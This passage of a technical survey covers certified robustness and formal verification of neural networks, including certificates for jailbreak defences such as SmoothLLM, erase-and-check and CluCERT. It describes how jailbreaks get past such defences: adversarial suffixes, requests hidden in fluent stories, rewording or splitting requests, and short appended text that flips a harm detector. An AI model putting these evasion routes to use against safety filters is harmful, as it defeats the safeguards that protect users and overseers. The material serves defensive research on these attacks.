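The true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point for the network trained on the bound, but it could be anywhere between 0.3 and 35.2 per cent for the network trained on random swaps. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists. Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent.

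Certificates of this type are proofs about a network with fixed weights, so they hold with certainty. However, the computed ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with depth and became too loose to certify anything for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Today's language models are far larger, so researchers who wanted certificates for them needed a method that does not trace values through the layers.

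### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed such a method for images. They turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which labels a picture by a vote over noisy copies:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Every colour value in a copy receives its own random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so f receives mostly copies that it could also have received before the attack, and the vote can change only a little.

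The exact limit follows from a worst case. Take a classifier with two labels, and let f return "stop sign" on a share pA of the cloud around x. Among all classifiers with that share, the one that suffers most from a shift δ divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and returns "stop sign" only on the side that the cloud is leaving. After the shift, its share of "stop sign" votes is

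Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. The label stays the same as long as this share exceeds one half, which requires ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two labels, pB stands for the share of the runner-up, and the certified radius is

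R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone, because for any longer shift, some classifier with the same shares changes its label.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At worst, a shift of length 0.3 could lower the winning share from 90 to 75 per cent, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50.

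When colour values run from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single value by 163 of the 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a small CIFAR-10 picture, the radius allows about 3 steps per value. Adversarial training commonly allows up to 8 steps for every value, a total distance of up to 1.74, which is nearly three times the certified radius. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows less than half a step per value when spread over all of them.

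Adding more noise widens the guaranteed region but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. The classifiers used at these three radii correctly labelled 67, 57 and 44 per cent of unattacked pictures, respectively.

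A smoothing certificate is weaker than a proof about a fixed network in two respects. First, it is statistical, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower estimate of pA, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a given certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this estimate limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example above. Second, the certificate applies to g rather than f, so a developer has to deploy the vote itself and run f on many noisy copies of each input. The deployed system abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie without leaving the certified region.

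Randomized smoothing works with a classifier of any size and design. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a researcher can apply it to a commercial model without seeing the weights.

### Voting over damaged prompts

Bell-curve noise cannot be added to text, but a program can alter a prompt in other ways, such as by replacing characters at random. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to defend against jailbreaks. It exploits the fragility of automatically generated attacks, which typically append a suffix of nonsense characters to a harmful request. Changing a tenth of the suffix could cut the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent.

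SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy. The language model answers every copy, and a separate check labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

The certificate rests on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call "simplifying". They treat a suffix as k-unstable, which means that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, and always works otherwise. The probability that one copy is harmless, α, is then the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. For N copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

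Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^{N−t}

Suppose a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character adversarial suffix, and the attack fails once 8 characters of the suffix are changed. If SmoothLLM changes 24 random characters in each copy of the prompt, an average of 10 fall in the suffix, and the probability α that at least 8 do is 86 per cent. With ten copies, the defence succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the attack still works after 24 changes to the suffix, α is zero and there is no guarantee.

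Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two open models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks did not drop to zero at any particular k. For one automated attack on Llama 2, the rate followed the curve 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which gives 4.4 per cent after six changes and never falls below 1.3 per cent. They therefore replaced the old condition with a (k, ε)-unstable one, under which an attack may still succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In the example above, ε = 0.05 lowers the defence's guaranteed success from 99.9 to about 99.6 per cent.

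The new condition is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee depend on experiments with known attacks, which a defender needs to estimate k and ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes. A certificate for images needs no data about attacks. If a new attack used a suffix that is harder to disrupt, the formula would still be correct, but the estimates of k and ε would be wrong.

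The assumption is weakest for attacks written in ordinary language. If a user hides a harmful request in a fluent story, misspelling a few words hardly changes the request's meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several jailbreak defences, concludes that for such attacks SmoothLLM's bound falls towards the level of an undefended model.

### Searching for the original request

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) obtained a certificate without assuming that adversarial suffixes are fragile. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It applies the filter to the whole prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt.

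The guarantee holds because, if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognises the original as harmful, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the added tokens are. The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the procedure's accuracy on all such attacked versions.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed minimum detection rate was 92 per cent on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. A smaller classifier trained for the task reached 100 per cent on 120 of those requests. Kumar and colleagues also checked how often the procedure blocked safe prompts, because every shortened version is another chance for a false alarm. With a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure correctly labelled 97 per cent of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98 per cent using the trained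 classifier.

The procedure takes longer to run as the attacker gets more freedom. It has to try every position and length for a block of tokens inserted somewhere in the prompt, and every subset if the tokens can be scattered anywhere. In the scattered case, the average time per prompt with the faster filter rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six.

The guarantee also applies only to requests that the filter recognises as harmful. It covers a plain harmful request with tokens added, but not one that the attacker has reworded, translated or split over several messages. This limitation is not a defect in the proof, because erase-and-check relies on the filter to recognise harm and ensures only that added tokens cannot undo a correct verdict.

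### Synonyms and clusters

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also addresses word substitution, but for large language models. It uses a language model to rank the words of a prompt by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then makes many copies in which synonyms replace a random selection of these words, groups the copies by meaning, and takes the vote over only the largest group, on the theory that copies with a distorted meaning fall into other groups.

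For a shortened text of n words with s words left in place in each copy, the method certifies t changed words if

p_c − p_j > 2γΔ_t, where Δ_t = 1 − C(n − t, s)/C(n, s)

The left side is the winning label's lead over any other label, after allowing for sampling error. Δ_t is the probability that at least one changed word is among those left in place. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how stable the results remain when synonyms fill the gaps.

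The certificate depends heavily on γ. Suppose a text has 20 words, four of which stay in place in each copy, and the winning label leads by 95 to 5 per cent. The certificate then covers two changed words if γ = 1 and eight if γ = 0.5. Anyone relying on the larger number needs good evidence that γ is that low for every text an attacker could write. Wang and colleagues also count changes in the shortened text, but an attacker who changes one word of the full prompt could alter the ranking of the others, and so change several of the words that remain after shortening.

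### Two tokens and a short suffix

*Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such methods can guarantee for a capable model. It uses attacks to find an upper bound on robustness and proofs to find a lower bound, as Jia and colleagues had done for film reviews.

Chen and colleagues first measured an upper limit on robustness. They corrected a flaw in earlier automated attacks on language models, in which the text could be split into tokens one way during the attack's search and another way when the model answered. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence, and let the attack append 20 tokens to requests from AdvBench. They tested four deterministic defences, which treat the same prompt the same way every time, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The defences included a filter for improbable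 text and extra safety instructions in the prompt. Robustness was 0 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence, and 2 per cent in the other. Correcting the flaw had by itself lowered the measured robustness of most such defences by more than 30 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues still call these defences the most practical ones at present, since real attackers usually know little about the model and its safeguards. But the result shows that measured success rates can make weak defences look much stronger than they are.

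Randomized defences seemed to hold up well, with robustness between 62 and 88 per cent under the same attack. Chen and colleagues distrust these figures too, because successful attacks exist that the search did not find. Twenty tokens are enough to write "do not answer this question", which can change a detector's classification from harmful to safe. The randomness had kept the search from finding such attacks, so only a guaranteed lower bound could show how robust the defences were.

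To compute the guarantee, they looked for the worst detector that flags a share p_A of the damaged copies of a harmful prompt before the attack. That detector mainly flags copies that are likely before the attack and unlikely after it. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best set of items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. For bell-curve noise, the resulting radius matches the one Cohen and colleagues derived.

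The calculation explains why the guarantees for text are so small. If the smoothing hides each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, a copy hides every change with probability β^d. The detector is then guaranteed to flag at least p_A − (1 − β^d) of the copies. With β = 0.1 and a detector that flags every copy of the original (p_A = 1), the guaranteed share is 10 per cent for one changed token, 1 per cent for two and 0.1 per cent for three. To certify three tokens, the detector would have to treat a request as harmful when it flags as few as one copy in a thousand. Hiding more tokens raises these shares but leaves the detector less of the request to judge.

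Chen and colleagues built detectors from four language models and calculated the average number of changes the certificates cover. One version of the smoothing replaces random tokens, and the other replaces random characters, as SmoothLLM does.

| Model behind the detector | Changed tokens covered | Changed characters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.86 | 3.24 |
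| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The ceiling exists because a few changes can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Replacing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", which a detector should no longer flag. The certificate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is therefore close to the most any method could achieve on these short requests. On longer requests the gap to the ceiling can be wider, and Chen and colleagues think closing it may take a fundamental change to the method.

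On average, the certificate covers an added suffix of up to 6.41 tokens. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for GPT-4o, but its results table gives it for Llama 3.) Researchers usually test attacks of about 20 tokens. Commercial models could already read 200,000 tokens at once in 2024, about 31,000 times the certified length, so an attacker who can give such a model a document can add far more text than the certificate covers.

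The certified length depends heavily on β. It is 6.41 at β = 0.25 and 11.47 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the detector ignores the suffix, so the certified length is infinite and the method becomes the same as that of Kumar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues doubt that an infinite length is desirable, because a few added tokens can legitimately change what a prompt means. For example, a user may quote a dangerous request and then ask why a model should refuse it.

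All of these figures are for a detector that examines the prompt. Chen and colleagues also describe how to certify the model's answers, given a perfect judge of which answers are safe, but they say their bound may be too weak to be practical for this purpose. A certified detector is still fairly close to current practice, since OpenAI already places classifiers around its flagship model.

### Do certificates provide security?

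*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates do much less for a deployed system than the word suggests. Its main objection is that a certificate can hold for a wrong label as well as a right one, so a picture that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. This causes no trouble in a research paper, because the researchers know the true label of every test picture, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't know the true labels of the pictures it receives.

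A classifier can be certified as robust and still be useless. For example, if it gives the same label 75 per cent of the votes on every picture, the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 certifies every picture to a radius of 0.34.

Attackers can also choose a different way of measuring changes from the one a certificate uses, and Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate for one measure can shrink sharply under another. The radius of 0.64, for example, covers only 3 of the 8 steps per colour value that a standard attack on CIFAR-10 may use. Certificates may also help attackers narrow their search by showing where no adversarial example exists. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

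They conclude from this that certificates may amount to "security theater". An operator who trusts a guarantee may neglect other safeguards. They add that certification research remains at a low level of technical readiness, and that researchers test methods on a few standard datasets and rarely compare their practical requirements. This is consistent with OpenAI's reported safeguards, which do not include certificates.

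A certificate can be useful without detecting attacks, so the objection about distinction is weaker than it appears. Suppose a system classifies a certain share of labelled test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. If an attacker alters any of these pictures by less than 0.5, the system still labels it correctly, even if the operator doesn't know which pictures were altered. This certified share is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attacks of this size, provided that the pictures in use resemble those in the test. The useless classifier in the example would score poorly on this measure, because its certified share could not exceed its low accuracy.

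Erase-and-check handles this problem even better, because it searches the prompt it receives for the harmful request that an attacker may have started from. It also needs a guarantee only for harmful prompts, since, as Kumar and colleagues point out, few people would disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one to have it refused. But the assumption that test cases resemble real ones is harder to defend here, because the attacker chooses the request and can look for one that the filter misses even without an adversarial suffix.

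Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, and their worry about false confidence is mostly about how people present certificates. Measured success rates can also create false confidence, as happened with the defences that fell to 0 per cent. The more serious problem is that the certified changes don't match those an attacker can actually make. A guard classifier with a certificate for suffixes would permanently block one family of automated attacks, but an attacker could easily reword the request instead.

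## Formal verification of networks

A robustness certificate covers a single property, that the label stays the same near a given input. In formal verification, the engineer chooses the property ψ as well as the set X of inputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove for the finished network f that

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

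Formal verification requires the property being checked to be a precise mathematical statement. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it would be hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties, such as robustness to small input changes or limits on a controller's output. Writing a precise property for a chatbot's answer is even harder than writing one for a picture of a dog.

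### Splitting into cases

Most of this research concerns networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum s and outputs ReLU(s) = max(s, 0), so it either passes the sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a verifier has determined which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values.

Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

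f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and ψ requires an output of at most 1. The second term then always equals x₂ and the third is always 0. Only the first unit is undecided, because x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative. That leaves two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the output is 0 + x₂ = x₂, which is also at most 1.

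This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, but with n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the worst case for verifiers that split on undecided units, and each case takes work proportional to the number of weights. A network with 300 undecided units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

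Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and two colleagues tried to avoid most of these cases with Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear problems. Reluplex lets a candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs these one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing. The solver is complete, meaning it always reaches the right answer given enough time.

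The same paper showed why verification can take a very long time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit it with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a or not b or c", can all hold at once.

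The translation turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 0 if the example condition holds and 1 if it fails. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 rules out values in between. An input that makes all these expressions 0 solves the original problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

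NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are easier to verify. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools gave the right answer on all 100.

The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Another entry in the competition contains networks that a program has rewritten to have more undecided units while computing the same outputs. The winning tool settled only 78 per cent of the cases in that entry.

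### Bounds and how they loosen

Bound propagation avoids splitting. Its simplest form is the interval method that Jia and colleagues used for film reviews. To find the lowest possible value of each weighted sum, the verifier combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest inputs. It does the reverse to find the highest value.

The interval method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if two units h₁ and h₂ both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, each unit's output also lies between 0 and 1. If the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, the result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. Reaching either end of that range would require one unit to output 1 while the other outputs 0, which can't happen because their outputs are always equal.

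A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each unit by straight lines and traces them back to the original inputs. If a sum s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1

In the example, s = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. With λ = ½, each unit's output lies between s/2 and (s + 1)/2, so h₁ − h₂ lies between −½ and ½. This range is half as wide as before but still not exact. Splitting on the sign of s gives exactly 0 in both cases.

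For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, intervals give an upper bound of 2 and straight lines give 1.5. Neither is low enough to prove that the output stays at or below 1. Loose bounds never lead to a false proof, which researchers call soundness, but they are often too loose to show whether a claim is true.

Modern verifiers combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole problem. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem in two at one undecided unit, computes new bounds for each half, and keeps splitting any half that is still unresolved. Good bounds resolve many halves early, so the search usually covers far fewer than 2ⁿ cases. The most successful tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes λ to tighten its bounds and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.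 It won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

### The 2025 competition

Seven tools took part in the final evaluation in 2025. Each received a network, a property and a time limit, and ran on a rented machine with at most one graphics processor. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 25 sets of networks. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
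|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generator with a checking network (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 of 21 |
| Image classifier, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 175 of 200 |
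| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 18 of 18 |

Verifiers have improved considerably on the collision networks, which use five numbers describing the situation to advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. Early attempts to verify these networks took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds each. Of the four methods, formal verification has therefore come closest to achieving its aim, at least for small controllers like these.

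Parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 cases and left more than a third of the transformer cases open. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a small change to a single pixel, which leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. VGG-16 also had only 18 cases and was in the competition's extended track, for entries that fewer than half of the participants voted to include. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs (a distance and four numbers that vary the scene).

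The vision transformer result should also be interpreted cautiously. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, but these ones classify pictures. The α,β-CROWN developers proposed this entry and simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. One has two layers and the other three, and they correctly label about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered pictures. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit in research on attacks.

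The developers also removed pictures on which an attack succeeded and pictures that a simpler method could already verify. The settled share of 62.5 per cent therefore covers only moderately difficult cases and does not measure how many ordinary pictures these networks handle robustly. The 7-billion-weight models that Jain and colleagues trained on hostile prompts are about 90,000 times larger than these transformers.

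The sentence classifier, safeNLP, is the only entry that deals with language. It recognises either medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the competition's version reduces to 30. The proof covers less than the name could suggest, because the verified network is only the small classifier that reads these 30 numbers.

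The researchers defined the input set X by generating variants of a sentence, with changed characters, words or phrasing, and drawing the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box but does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rephrasing could produce a point outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, so the 647 failures are not necessarily sentences that would fool the classifier.

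Kaulen and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers could screen the inputs of larger systems, much as frontier developers' guard classifiers already do. But the proof would not cover the separate network that first turns the text into numbers, so an attacker could target that network instead.

Verification tools improve each year, so the 2025 figures may understate what the best tools can now do. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) lists 24 and 25 July 2026 as the dates for presenting the next results.

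### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A language model contains operations that loosen bounds more than ReLU units do. The central one is attention, which lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. For every token i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them lists of numbers. The result for token n is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

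hₙ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₙ·kⱼ)

The formula for the weights wᵢ is called softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1.

Bounds already loosen at the product qₙ·kᵢ, because the query and the key both depend on the input. In the simplest case, both equal a number x between −1 and 1. Their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 because it treats the two copies of x as independent.

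Softmax is a second source of imprecision. If two tokens both have scores between −1 and 1, each token's weight must lie between 0.12 and 0.88. An interval calculation that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1.

Even with the exact range for each weight, the verifier may not account for the weights adding up to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but bounding each weight separately gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

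Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each position by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If there are only two numbers, a between 1 and 2 and b between −2 and −1, normalisation always turns a into exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and the standard deviation between 1 and 2, so it gives a range from 0.25 to 2.5 for the normalised a. If earlier layers have widened the ranges of a and b until they overlap, the standard deviation could be 0, and the upper bound becomes enormous.

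The vision transformers in the competition used batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so it is a linear step and adds no approximation error to the verifier's bounds. This makes verification easier, but the proofs apply to the altered design, and language models generally rescale their activations using statistics computed from each input.

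Straight-line bounds reduce all these errors, but splitting can't remove them as it does for ReLU. A ReLU unit becomes exactly linear once the verifier knows the sign of its input, whereas products and exponentials stay curved on even the smallest piece. Each split therefore only tightens the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification with such smooth functions is at least as hard as with ReLU, and that its exact complexity is still unknown.

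Attention also spreads uncertainty through the text. If an attacker can change one token, its key and value affect every later position, and each further layer mixes the uncertain results again. This repeats with every token the model writes.

### Two attempts to reach larger models

Memory is one practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease it by splitting the verifier α,β-CROWN across two GPUs, with techniques that developers already use to train large models.

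Their first technique splits the weights and the bound calculation between the processors. On a test network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. They measured memory and did not prove any useful property of a trained model, but the test shows that a verifier can compute bounds for a network with a billion weights if the network is shallow enough.

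The technique was less accurate on deeper networks. To limit communication between the processors, it falls back on intervals in some places. In tests on three classifiers for handwritten digits, its bounds almost matched those from a single processor in the shallowest network but differed by up to 792 in the deepest. Such bounds are still sound, but they are probably far too loose to show which of the ten digits has the highest score.

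The second technique stores half the weights on each processor and reassembles each layer when it is needed. It gave the same bounds as one processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. The saving disappeared with branch and bound, because the weights were a tiny share of the memory used. For a digit classifier, they took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for all the cases in progress took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

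Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this technique to prove a property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier, but a single processor proved the same property with slightly less memory. They also ran it on one of the competition's vision transformers, which has about 75,000 parameters. The search processed 78 cases in ten rounds and matched the single-processor run exactly, but they report no completed proof. So far the work has shown that verification can run on two processors, but it has not extended the range of networks that anyone can verify.

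In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) aim instead to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model that existing methods can analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a numerical weight. A text's score is the product of the weights along each path, summed over all paths. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and checking such automata.

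The replacement takes two steps:

1. Rewrite a single attention layer as a procedure that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals for the weighted average.
2. Record the output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length, arrange the results in a table, and compress the table into an automaton with r states.

If the table is regular enough (its rank is r), the automaton gives exactly the same outputs as the procedure for all texts up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the error depends on how much information the compression loses.

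The first step needs the query of the last token from the start, so it reproduces attention at one position with a known query but does not reproduce a model that reads text from left to right. The second step needs only outputs, so a researcher could apply it directly to a transformer, but the table soon becomes too large to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and pieces of up to two tokens, it has about 10¹⁰ rows and as many columns. Storing its 10²⁰ entries at four bytes each would take 400 million terabytes. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

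They also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs match a known automaton, using only samples from the model. The test allows a total difference of ε between the two probability distributions. If the automaton never produces forbidden text and the model passes, the model's probability of producing forbidden text is at most ε/2, unless the test result is wrong. Such a bound would be useful for a language model, but the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the length of the text, and someone would first need an automaton that closely approximates the model.

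### From the proof to the running model

A proof usually treats a network as a formula over exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and compiled versions of a network can add the same numbers in a different order, so their results can differ slightly.

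Rounding caused problems in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools both strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth. Under strict scoring, the tool NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 networks, and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 cases, so at least 19 had both a "proof" and a counterexample. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. Rounding may not be the only cause, since NNV also offers a faster method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

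Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One set in the competition has 50 properties that are all false, with counterexamples placed where a gradient search is unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs of 12 of these properties, and CORA of 18. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to all 50, though its developers had designed the set.

An engineer can allow for rounding by making the bounds slightly wider. PyRAT, the tool in third place, produces bounds that remain valid under rounding, according to its developers. Allowing for rounding works best when the verified network and the running network perform the same operations. Companies often store a language model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and they may run the model on several types of chip. A proof about the original weights does not cover the compressed ones unless the engineer also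 proves a limit on the difference between them. Every further round of training also changes the weights.

Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. These proofs would catch many errors in the verifiers, but they would apply only to the network in the file. An engineer would have to show separately that the compiled model on the chip behaves the same way.

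## Bayesian uncertainty estimation

Bayesian methods estimate whether a network has learned enough to be right about a new input, which even a complete proof about the network does not establish. Many other sets of weights would have fitted the training data about as well, and networks with those weights may agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian methods treat this disagreement as a warning that the network's answer may be wrong.

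### Averaging over possible networks

The Bayesian prediction for an input x, given training data D, is an average over all possible weights θ:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The first factor is the prediction of a network with weights θ. The second is the posterior, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ). The posterior is therefore higher for weights that explain the data well and that seemed plausible beforehand, as measured by the prior p(θ).

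Suppose only three sets of weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For one photograph, they give "stop sign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The Bayesian prediction is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73. Ordinary training would keep only the first set and predict 0.9.

Wilson (2019) argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that averaging predictions over possible weights makes a method Bayesian, more than using a prior or Bayes' rule does. He expects this averaging to help neural networks in particular, because many different settings of their weights fit the data. His argument also implies that the benefit shrinks as data accumulate, because the posterior narrows around the best weights and the average approaches the ordinary prediction.

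### Ignorance and noise

Two models' predictions can average 0.5 for different reasons. If one model predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, and more data could show which model is right. Both models might instead predict 0.5, perhaps because the sign in a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, and more training data would not help with that.

Entropy separates the two. For a yes-or-no question it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

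| Predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise in the data | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

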